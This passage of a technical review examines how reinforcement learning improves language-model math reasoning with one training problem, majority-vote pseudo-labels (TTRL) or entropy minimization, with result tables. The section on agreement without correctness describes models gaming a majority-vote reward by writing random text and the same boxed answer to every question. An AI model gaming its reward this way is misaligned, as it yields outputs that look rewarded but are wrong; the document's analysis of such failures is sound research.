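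Accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% before step 100, and learning should have stopped once every rollout was correct. It continued because the training objective included an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more options, and this variety caused occasional mistakes. If 99.5% of rollouts are correct, about 5 of the 128 groups still contain a mistake. These few mistakes produce strong corrections, because in a group with a single mistake, the wrong rollout has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the seven correct ones has an advantage of +0.38.

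### What happens after the model has solved it

Test scores kept rising long after the model had mastered its training problem. With the sail problem, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between step 100 and step 1,540. With a geometry problem about a circle, it rose by 9.9 points between step 500 and step 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this "post-saturation generalization". They did not see it when they trained the model on the 1,209 problems. Test scores then stopped improving after about step 1,000, although the model had not yet mastered those problems.

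After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts at the sail problem, the model's solutions to it became gibberish that mixed the correct calculation with long strings of unrelated words and code fragments in several languages. The reward didn't penalize nonsense if the final answer was right, and the entropy bonus probably encouraged it. The model still wrote readable solutions to the test problems, and at step 1,860 it solved 74% of MATH-500.

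Wang and colleagues conjecture that the entropy bonus leads the model to try new ways of writing solutions, while the reward on the one problem penalises any that no longer reach the answer. They leave a rigorous test to future work.

They also found that the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" became more common in test responses late in training, which they take as a sign of more complex reasoning. Such words are weak evidence of that. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 cases.

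The improvement extended beyond the subject of the training problem. After training on the circle problem, the model's best MATH-500 checkpoint scored 89.5% on algebra, up from 37.1%, and 83.9% on number theory, up from 24.2%. Its geometry score rose less, from 39.0% to 63.4%. Training on the same problem also raised accuracy on a set of easier multiple-choice science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. These broad gains could mean that the model reasons better in general, but they would also appear if it had only learned to finish its answers, because unfinished answers are marked wrong in every subject.

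### Which parts of the training matter

The training objective had four components: the policy-gradient loss, which uses the advantages; the entropy bonus; the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty; and weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero. Wang and colleagues removed components and changed the label on the sail problem. The table gives each run's best score on each test.

| Components | Label | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
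|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Policy gradient | 12.8 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL penalty | 12.8 | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| All four | 12.8 | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Weight decay, KL penalty | 12.8 | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Entropy bonus | Not used | 63.4% | 8.8% |
| All four | 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| All four | 4 | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| All four | A number the model never guesses | 64.4% | 9.6% |

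The policy gradient alone produces most of the gain. Weight decay makes almost no difference, which helps to rule out grokking as the explanation for the late improvement. In grokking, a neural network memorises its training data and much later begins to do well on new data, and weight decay strongly affects when this happens. The entropy bonus adds a few points, and without it the model improved little after about step 150.

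The entropy bonus alone, without any reward, raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points in 20 steps, but the model's outputs then became random and its accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the brief gain came from better formatting. Other researchers have raised scores by doing the opposite, training a model to lower its entropy on one example.

The runs with different labels show that the label need not be correct, but a wrong one can do harm. Correcting it from 12.8 to 12.7 made little difference. When the model never guessed the label, only the entropy bonus had an effect, so the score was close to that of the bonus alone. Training with the label 4 produced a worse result because the model sometimes gave that answer, and training rewarded the faulty solutions that led to it.

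### How much of the gain is format

Wang and colleagues also trained on the sail problem with a format reward. The table compares this reward with the one for matching the answer key. Minerva Math contains undergraduate science problems, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems. Except for the starting scores, each column gives results from the checkpoint with the best average score.

| Test | Before training | Sail problem, format reward | Sail problem, answer reward | 1,209 problems, answer reward |
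|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0% | 65.4% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 32.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 33.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Average | 17.6% | 29.2% | 35.0% | 35.9% |

The format reward alone produced 80% of the gain from training on one problem on MATH-500, and two thirds of the average gain. It accounted for a similar share of the gain from the 1,209 problems. The model in this comparison therefore first had to learn to give a readable answer, whether it trained on one problem or many.

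The improvement came from more than boxing answers that were already there. Wang and colleagues used another model, QwQ-32B, to check whether each MATH-500 response contained the correct answer, boxed or not. Before training, it found one in 35.8% of responses, almost the same as the official score. The untrained model repeated itself until it reached the length limit in as many as 40% of its responses on this test. In the first 60 steps of training, the share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 59.6% to 97.4%, and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8%. The next 1,800 steps added only about 4 points to accuracy.

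Putting the sail problem in the prompt as an example, along with a solution the model itself had written, also helped without any training. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 17.6% to 25.5%. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 22.4% to 37.4%, about five sixths of the gain from one-problem training, which raised it to 40.2%.

Format explains only part of the gain. The answer reward raised the average score 5.8 points more than the format reward did, although both led to similar shares of boxed answers. The content of the problem also mattered. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to its last step, finding the cube root of 2048, the average score reached only 30.0%, barely above the score with the format reward. They suggest that a problem with several steps gives the model more varied solutions to explore.

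Two aspects of the measurements make these gains look larger than they were. Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the tests themselves, which favours every trained model over the untrained one. Their software also saved models at a higher numerical precision, which alone raised the untrained model's average from 17.6% to 19.6%. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a gain of 17 points, but together they make differences of one or two points between runs hard to interpret.

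### Other models

Training on one problem was less helpful for models outside the Qwen2.5-Math base series. The table gives average accuracy on the same six tests, and its third column shows results after training on the sail problem alone.

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
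| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model, which had learned from the solutions of a stronger reasoning model, training on one problem worked much less well than training on the larger set. Training on sixteen worked nearly as well. The Llama model gained little from either the single problem or the larger set, and its performance began to fall before step 200 in almost every run. Matching the result of 1,209 problems is therefore impressive only when those problems help the model much.

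In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They trained for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and compared a problem chosen by the variance method with problems drawn at random. Qwen2.5-7B started at 40.8% on MATH-500 and reached 65.2% with the chosen problem, 58.7% with a random one and 71.0% with the full training set. The result with a random problem was only slightly better than the 57.5% the model reached with random rewards in the same study. Llama's score fell by about 2 points with either single problem but rose by 6.1 points with the full set.

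### Where one problem fails

Wu, Wang and colleagues ran a harder test by training both models on single logic puzzles from SynLogic, a computer-generated collection of 35 puzzle types. Qwen2.5-7B improved greatly on tasks it could often solve when given several attempts. On Operation tasks, which require calculations with newly defined symbols, its accuracy rose from 27.2% to 60.4% after training on one random puzzle. On SynLogic itself, its accuracy fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, while the full training set raised it to 42.6%, so the model could learn these puzzles but not from one example. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that one-problem training works only where a model is already good at the type of task.

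One of their runs gives little support to this conclusion. The variance method picked a puzzle that neither model ever solved, an equation with its digits replaced by question marks. The models therefore received no rewards to learn from, and their failure to improve on other hard puzzles is not evidence about one-problem training. Yet the paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B gained 42 points on Operation tasks after training on this puzzle. It does not explain the gain, although a run without rewards should leave the model almost unchanged.

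Two further runs are more informative because they did have a learning signal. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in one run on a word-sorting puzzle that it initially solved in 5 of 16 attempts, and in the other on a bracket-matching puzzle that it solved in 1 of 16. Both models soon mastered their training puzzle and got better at puzzles of the same type, but not at other types. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a geometry problem could improve algebra because the model already knew algebra. Qwen2.5-7B had no similar ability in most of these puzzles for training to bring out.

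### Work from 2026

Later research extended the result to other school and university subjects. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on single mathematics problems for 140 steps and tested it on mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering and other fields. Training on one prealgebra problem raised its average score from 6.4% to 29.2%, compared with 19.5% after training on the roughly 8,000 problems of the MATH collection and 25.0% after training on a selected set of 1,389 problems.

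A low starting score again accounts for part of the gain. Before training, the model scored 3.3% on computer science, and a single worked example in the prompt raised this to as much as 35.0%. Training on the prealgebra problem raised it further, to 49.5%. The choice of problem also mattered more here than in the earlier experiments. Training on a geometry problem lowered the model's mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.5% but raised its science scores.

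*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) addresses the amount of computation training requires, a problem Wang and colleagues left unsolved. Its method updates the model on one problem per batch but keeps choosing new problems, partly based on how much their rewards fluctuate. This reduces the number of rollouts, but the model learns from more than one problem over the course of training.

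These studies do not establish that one problem is enough for newer models. Li and colleagues' main experiments use a model from 2024, and recent base models have much less room for this kind of gain. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1% on MATH-500 as a base model and 92.1% after all of its further training. Such a model cannot gain 37 points on that test, so a fair trial would need harder problems on which it still often fails.

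## Can a model learn from its own majority answer?

Training on a single problem still requires a known correct answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that requires none, called Test-Time Reinforcement Learning. The model answers each problem many times and is rewarded for answers that match its most frequent one. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. The method works because the most frequent answer is often right, but it breaks down in long training runs, where the model learns to give the same answer each time whether or not it is right.

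### From votes to rewards

For each problem, the current model writes 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label. It then keeps 32 of the 64 solutions for training and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The rest is ordinary GRPO. The next time the same problem comes up, the program computes the label again from the updated model's solutions, so the label can change. Shao and colleagues instead kept the untrained model's labels throughout.

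TTRL also trains on the test questions, without their answers, and then measures accuracy on those same questions. For AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues went through the 30 problems 80 times, so the model wrote about 5,000 solutions to each. No answers leak, but the score isn't comparable with the score of a model that hasn't trained on the questions. It shows how well a model can do on a fixed set of questions with much more computation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on the benchmarks it had not trained on.

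The table gives accuracy before and after TTRL, with a separate training run for each test. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
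| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 34.8% → 56.6% | 60.5% → 80.5% | 31.8% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Models from other developers improved too, though usually by less. Two Mistral models gained 10.2 and 5.4 points on MATH-500, but one of them fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME, so the method can help even after extensive training. Chance differences between runs seem modest. In their code repository, Zuo and colleagues report three runs that ended at 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

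### Right votes and wrong votes

Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its samples and spreads the other 60% over many wrong answers, none with more than 5%. In 64 samples, the correct answer appears about 26 times and any single wrong answer about 3 times at most, so the majority vote almost always produces the right label. Each rollout then gets the same reward it would get from an answer key, even though most of the model's answers are wrong.

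Suppose that 30% of the samples agree on one wrong answer, 10% are correct, and 60% are scattered over other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but the scattered 60% still earn 0, as they would with the true label. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Answer | Share of samples | Advantage with the true label | Advantage with the majority label |
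|---|---|---|---|
| Popular wrong answer | 30% | −0.33 | +1.53 |
| Correct answer | 10% | +3.00 | −0.65 |
| Other wrong answers | 60% | −0.33 | −0.65 |

With a lucky hit, training still discourages the scattered wrong answers. If many of them come from rambling or careless solutions, the model may learn to avoid such solutions on other problems too. But training also discourages the correct answer and makes the popular mistake more likely, so the lucky hit doesn't help on this particular problem. In the notation used earlier for faulty checkers, J is 1 when the vote is right. Here it is −1/3, because the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts a third of the incorrect ones.

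Zuo and colleagues use lucky hits to explain why TTRL works on AIME 2024. At the start of training, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered. The researchers consider these rewards a reliable foundation for learning. But the model solves only about 13% of these problems in a single attempt, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would be right about 87% of the time and would teach the model nothing. Anything the model can learn about correct answers comes from the 37% of labels that are right.

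Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that majority voting discards any information in the other answers.

Repeated updates make either kind of vote more extreme. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how the share p of the majority answer changes if the label stays fixed and training reaches the best possible policy for it:

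$$p'=\frac{a\,p}{a\,p+1-p},\qquad a=e^{1/\beta}$$

where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the model at the start of that update. With a equal to 2, two such updates raise the correct answer in the first example from 40% to 57% and then 73%. In the second example, they raise the wrong answer from 30% to 46% and then 63%, while the correct answer falls from 10% to 7.7% and then 5.3%. A real update goes only part of the way. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the majority's share still approaches 100%, provided that the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update strengthens it.

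### Beating the starting model's vote

Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL can raise a model's average accuracy above what the starting model achieves by voting. After training on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy was more than 20 points above the starting model's accuracy with a 16-sample vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy after training exceeded the starting model's 64-sample vote on every benchmark they compared. These gains could not occur if training on one problem never affected another, because TTRL could then at best turn each initial majority into the model's only answer.

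Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that improving on some problems makes the model's majority answers more accurate on others, which gives it better labels to train on. The majority vote did become more accurate during training on AMC. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores under TTRL also stayed close to those of a model they trained on the same questions with the true answers.

But better labels do not necessarily make a model better at mathematics. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Before training, the model scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 22.3% on the hardest. Since the gap was so small, it must have been failing at something other than mathematics. It wrote its longest responses to the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training, its responses to those problems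 averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy on them was 71.2%, compared with 39.2% on the hardest. The previous section described the same model repeating itself until it reached the token limit, so much of its gain probably came from learning to finish its responses.

A second group found a smaller advantage over voting. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) independently developed nearly the same method, which they call Self-Rewarded Training. They describe TTRL as equivalent to using their method on test questions. When they compared 32-sample votes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after this training, they found "relatively limited" gains. Voting without any training would therefore have supplied a good part of the improvement over a single attempt.

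### Agreement without correctness

In their main experiments, Shafayat and colleagues trained models on problems separate from the test sets, which were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and 17,398 competition problems released with the DAPO algorithm. With the first two, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's best scores from training on majority answers matched those from training on true answers. With the DAPO problems, which are harder, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and fell sharply. Training on true answers kept improving the model. Training on majority answers for the MATH problems led to the same collapse after more than two passes through them.

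As accuracy fell, the reward jumped to near its maximum. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same boxed answer, almost regardless of the question. This strategy maximizes a majority-vote reward, because a model that answers 7 to every problem always matches its own majority answer.

Training on a small test set is less likely to make the model give every problem the same answer. With only 30 AIME problems, the sampled answers to each problem soon agree, so the advantages fall to zero. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that learning stops before the model starts giving one answer to everything. A large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the samples disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement.

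He, Zuo and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on subsets of the DAPO problems for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The model drifted about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512.

They then chose 32 problems on which the majority answer appeared in more than 40% of the model's 64 samples and was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps every label was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. This resembles the second worked example on a larger scale. The model cannot have learned the right answers to its training problems, so whatever improved its test scores must have been more general, such as a habit of finishing solutions or a stronger preference for answers it already favoured.

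Adjusting the settings delayed collapse in the large-scale runs but did not prevent it. More rollouts per problem give a more reliable majority vote, but they led to earlier collapse. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. A penalty for drifting from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even the most stable combination that He, Zuo and colleagues found collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

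### Answers of middling frequency

Because collapse takes time, it matters a good deal which votes the model learns from beforehand. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 64 answers to each problem and compared how often an answer appeared with how often it was correct. Frequent answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were unpredictable. In a collection of 933 AIME problems, frequency was a fairly reliable guide to correctness only for answers that appeared at most 5 times or at least 45 times.

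GRPO gives extra weight to rollouts that match a doubtful majority answer. If 28 of 32 rollouts give the majority answer, each of them gets an advantage of +0.38. If only 4 do, each gets +2.65, seven times as much. This weighting makes sense with an answer key, because the rare rewarded answers are then correct. But when the label comes from a vote, few rewarded rollouts mean that the label itself is uncertain. When Yu, He and colleagues removed GRPO's rescaling of advantages, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.6% instead of 15.8% on AIME 2024 after TTRL, and 75.0% instead of 73.0% on MATH-500.

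Their full remedy has three parts. It selects only rollouts with the majority answer or the rarest answers, and caps the majority's share at half. It replaces the usual advantages with fixed values of +1 and −1. Finally, it samples 128 new responses to each problem, keeps a few that agree with the majority, and trains the model to imitate them. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 as each part is added.

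| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| TTRL | 45.9% | 40.3% | 35.3% |
| With selected rollouts | 46.1% | 40.0% | 38.7% |
| With fixed advantages as well | 47.0% | 41.5% | 39.7% |
| With final imitation as well | 52.9% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the final imitation stage provided 5.9 of the 7.0 points gained over TTRL. That stage makes the model more consistent but doesn't correct wrong labels or avoid doubtful ones, so most of the gain is weak evidence on whether middling answers were the problem. The Llama result is better evidence, because selecting rollouts provided 3.4 of the 4.5 points gained.

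### Other remedies

Shafayat and colleagues' simplest remedy is to stop training before the model collapses. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on all their tests, and a labelled sample of 1% of the training problems was enough to find that point. Taking all labels from the model as it was before reinforcement learning also kept training stable, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels. Accuracy was comparable to that of the original method. When trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, the model avoided collapse for three passes through the data and did about as well as when trained on the whole set with true answers. This remedy needs no answer key, because the frequency of the majority answer worked as a measure of easiness.

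Several later methods make it harder for a model to earn reward just by agreeing with its own majority answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from a second version of the question or from a separate model, so that the model being trained no longer judges itself directly. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalises overconfident rollouts and problems with inconsistent answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and otherwise relies more on identifying answers that are probably wrong.

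Another option is to encourage varied answers, but Hwang and Hwang (2026) show the limits of this in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* They prove, for a simplified model of training on one problem, that encouraging all answers equally doesn't change their ranking, so it can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the majority. They also added a bonus for rare answers when training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. They calculate that preventing collapse requires a bonus weight above 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G samples, or about 0.29 for groups of 32, if the bonus is added before GRPO rescales the rewards. Adding it afterward requires a weight two to three times as large. The bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1, so it is mainly useful when there is another way to pick out the correct answer.

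When the majority answer is wrong, correcting it requires information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, so that a verified minority answer can replace an unverified majority one. This makes the method somewhat more complex, and it helps only where a tool can check the work.

### Why the vote differs from a coin flip

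A coin-flip reward has a J of zero on every problem. A majority vote gives accurate rewards (a J of 1) on problems where the model's most frequent answer is correct, even if most of its attempts fail, and misleading rewards (a negative J) where that answer is wrong.

The results on GPQA-Diamond fit this account. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and wrong answers are split among only three options. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B scored 24.9% and 29.1% before training, which suggests that their most frequent answers were seldom better than guesses. TTRL changed their scores by +1.2 and −1.4 points, although the same models gained 40.3 and 36.7 points on MATH-500. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

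This may also be why majority votes help more model families than random rewards do. Random rewards can help only if training happens to strengthen a useful habit, such as Qwen2.5-Math's code reasoning, while majority votes can help any model whose most common answers are right often enough. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B meets that condition on MATH-500, where it gained 15.1 points with TTRL. Shao and colleagues also found that it improved with majority votes but not with random rewards.

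How long the benefit lasts still depends on the model. When He, Zuo and colleagues trained on the full DAPO set, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. Across seven models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers.

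## Can a model improve by becoming more confident, with no reward at all?

A majority vote needs final answers that a program can extract and compare. In 2025 several groups found that a model can improve without this step if training makes it more certain of whatever it writes. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 53.0% to 78.8% with ten training steps on one problem. Such training can work because a model's confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones. But it reinforces confident answers just as much when they are wrong, and in longer runs accuracy usually falls again.

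### Entropy as a loss and as a reward

A language model writes one token at a time, so researchers can measure its uncertainty at each token or over the whole response. The token-level entropy at position t is

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. Gao and colleagues average it over the T tokens of a response and use the average as the training loss:

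$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t$$

The training algorithm lowers this loss directly, without a reward or any comparison between responses. The negative of the same average can also be used as a reward, in which case GRPO favours the responses with the lowest entropy in their group.

Sequence-level entropy is the policy entropy defined earlier, a sum over all possible responses. Nobody can list them all, but the average of −log π(y|x) over sampled responses estimates the sum. Each response can therefore earn its own log-probability as a reward:

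$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, added the division by T to an earlier version of this reward.

The loss and the token-level reward change the model differently. If S is the sum of the token entropies in a response, the gradient of its average has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[S]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta S]+\mathbb{E}\big[S\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

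The left-hand term makes the model more certain at the positions it has reached, and the right-hand term moves probability toward responses that already had low entropy. According to *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026), the loss uses only the left-hand term and the token-level reward uses only the right-hand term, so neither fully minimizes the entropy. The sequence-level reward does, because the left-hand term averages to zero for −log π(y|x).

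### Why the favourite wins

Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a problem, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Its entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.673 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whichever response is correct. Raising A's probability to 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.325, while raising B's to 0.5 increases it to 0.693. Training to lower entropy therefore makes A more likely. At 0.9, accuracy rises from 60% to 90% if A is correct and falls from 40% to 10% if B is correct.

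The reward has the same effect. If six of ten rollouts answer A and four answer B, each A receives a reward of ln 0.6 = −0.511 and each B receives ln 0.4 = −0.916. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.82 and −1.22, the same as a majority vote would give.

The two signals differ for real responses because a model can word the same answer in many ways, and entropy also includes its uncertainty about wording. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* avoids the effect of wording by grouping responses with the same meaning and rewarding those in larger groups. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics tests and Qwen2.5-7B's from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

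### Lowering entropy without changing the model

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried three variants of entropy minimization and reported substantial gains in mathematics, physics and coding. The fine-tuning variant applies the token-level loss to the model's own unlabelled outputs. The reinforcement learning variant uses negative entropy as the only reward. The inference-only variant leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens as it writes, so that fewer tokens remain likely.

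The inference-only variant is the most useful for interpreting the others because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model learns nothing, so any gain must come from using its existing probabilities better. To the extent that lowering entropy at inference matches the gains from training, the training may not have taught the model anything either.

The most familiar way to lower entropy during generation is to lower the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Gao and colleagues found that their entropy-trained models scored lower as the sampling temperature rose, while models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often scored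 higher. They describe entropy minimization as a tool for shaping a model's probabilities rather than a way of learning.

Training still does something that a lower temperature cannot. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so sharpening affects the result only if it changes which token that is. Twenty steps of training with the token-level entropy reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.7% to 72.0%. Training must therefore have changed some of the most likely tokens, though the new ones may have ended a solution or opened an answer box rather than improved the mathematical steps.

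### One problem and ten steps

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sail problem that Wang and colleagues had used for training with a single answer. Gao and colleagues used the token-level loss and never showed the model the answer. The table compares their result with that of training on one problem with a reward for the correct answer. The last two tests cover logic puzzles and short Python programs.

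| Test | Before training | Entropy loss, 10 steps | Answer reward, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 53.0% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Minerva Math | 11.0% | 35.3% | 36.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 17.2% | 39.7% | 43.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 44.1% | 70.3% | 61.9% |
| Knights and Knaves | 1.0% | 17.4% | 5.8% |
| MBPP | 48.9% | 65.1% | 60.3% |

The method needs less information than ordinary training, but it still requires correct answers, because Gao and colleagues looked for a problem that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. Changing only the random seed could also change the average score on four mathematics tests by a factor of two. For their final results, Gao and colleagues preferred the training temperature with a wide spread of scores, because it offered a better chance of a high one. The table therefore shows what a good run can achieve rather than a typical result.

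Other models gained less. In the best runs, average accuracy on the four mathematics tests rose from 29.6% to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.6% to 24.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell from 44.1% to 39.1% for a model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning after entropy minimization improved accuracy, while entropy minimization after reinforcement learning steadily reduced it.

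A later version of the paper, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, still reports substantial gains with a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers pretrained from scratch after removing test problems from the data. Leaked problems therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Lower entropy may not be the cause of the improvement either. Wang and colleagues briefly improved accuracy by training with only an entropy bonus, which raises entropy, and Chen and colleagues found that accuracy and entropy can rise together. If raising and lowering entropy both help, the gain probably comes from an effect they share, such as less rambling.

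### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a different measure of confidence. Their method, Intuitor, replaces the reward in GRPO with self-certainty, the average divergence between a uniform distribution U over the vocabulary V and the model's next-token distribution:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)=-\frac{1}{T|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

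Entropy weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens barely affect it. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it rises sharply when the model gives some of them probabilities near zero. With three possible tokens, the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64 and a self-certainty of 0.51. The probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 have a higher entropy, 0.70, but a much higher self-certainty, 1.67. A model can therefore be nearly undecided between two tokens and still have high self-certainty.

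Zhao and colleagues trained on the 7,500 problems in the training part of MATH. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 53.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 43.6% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
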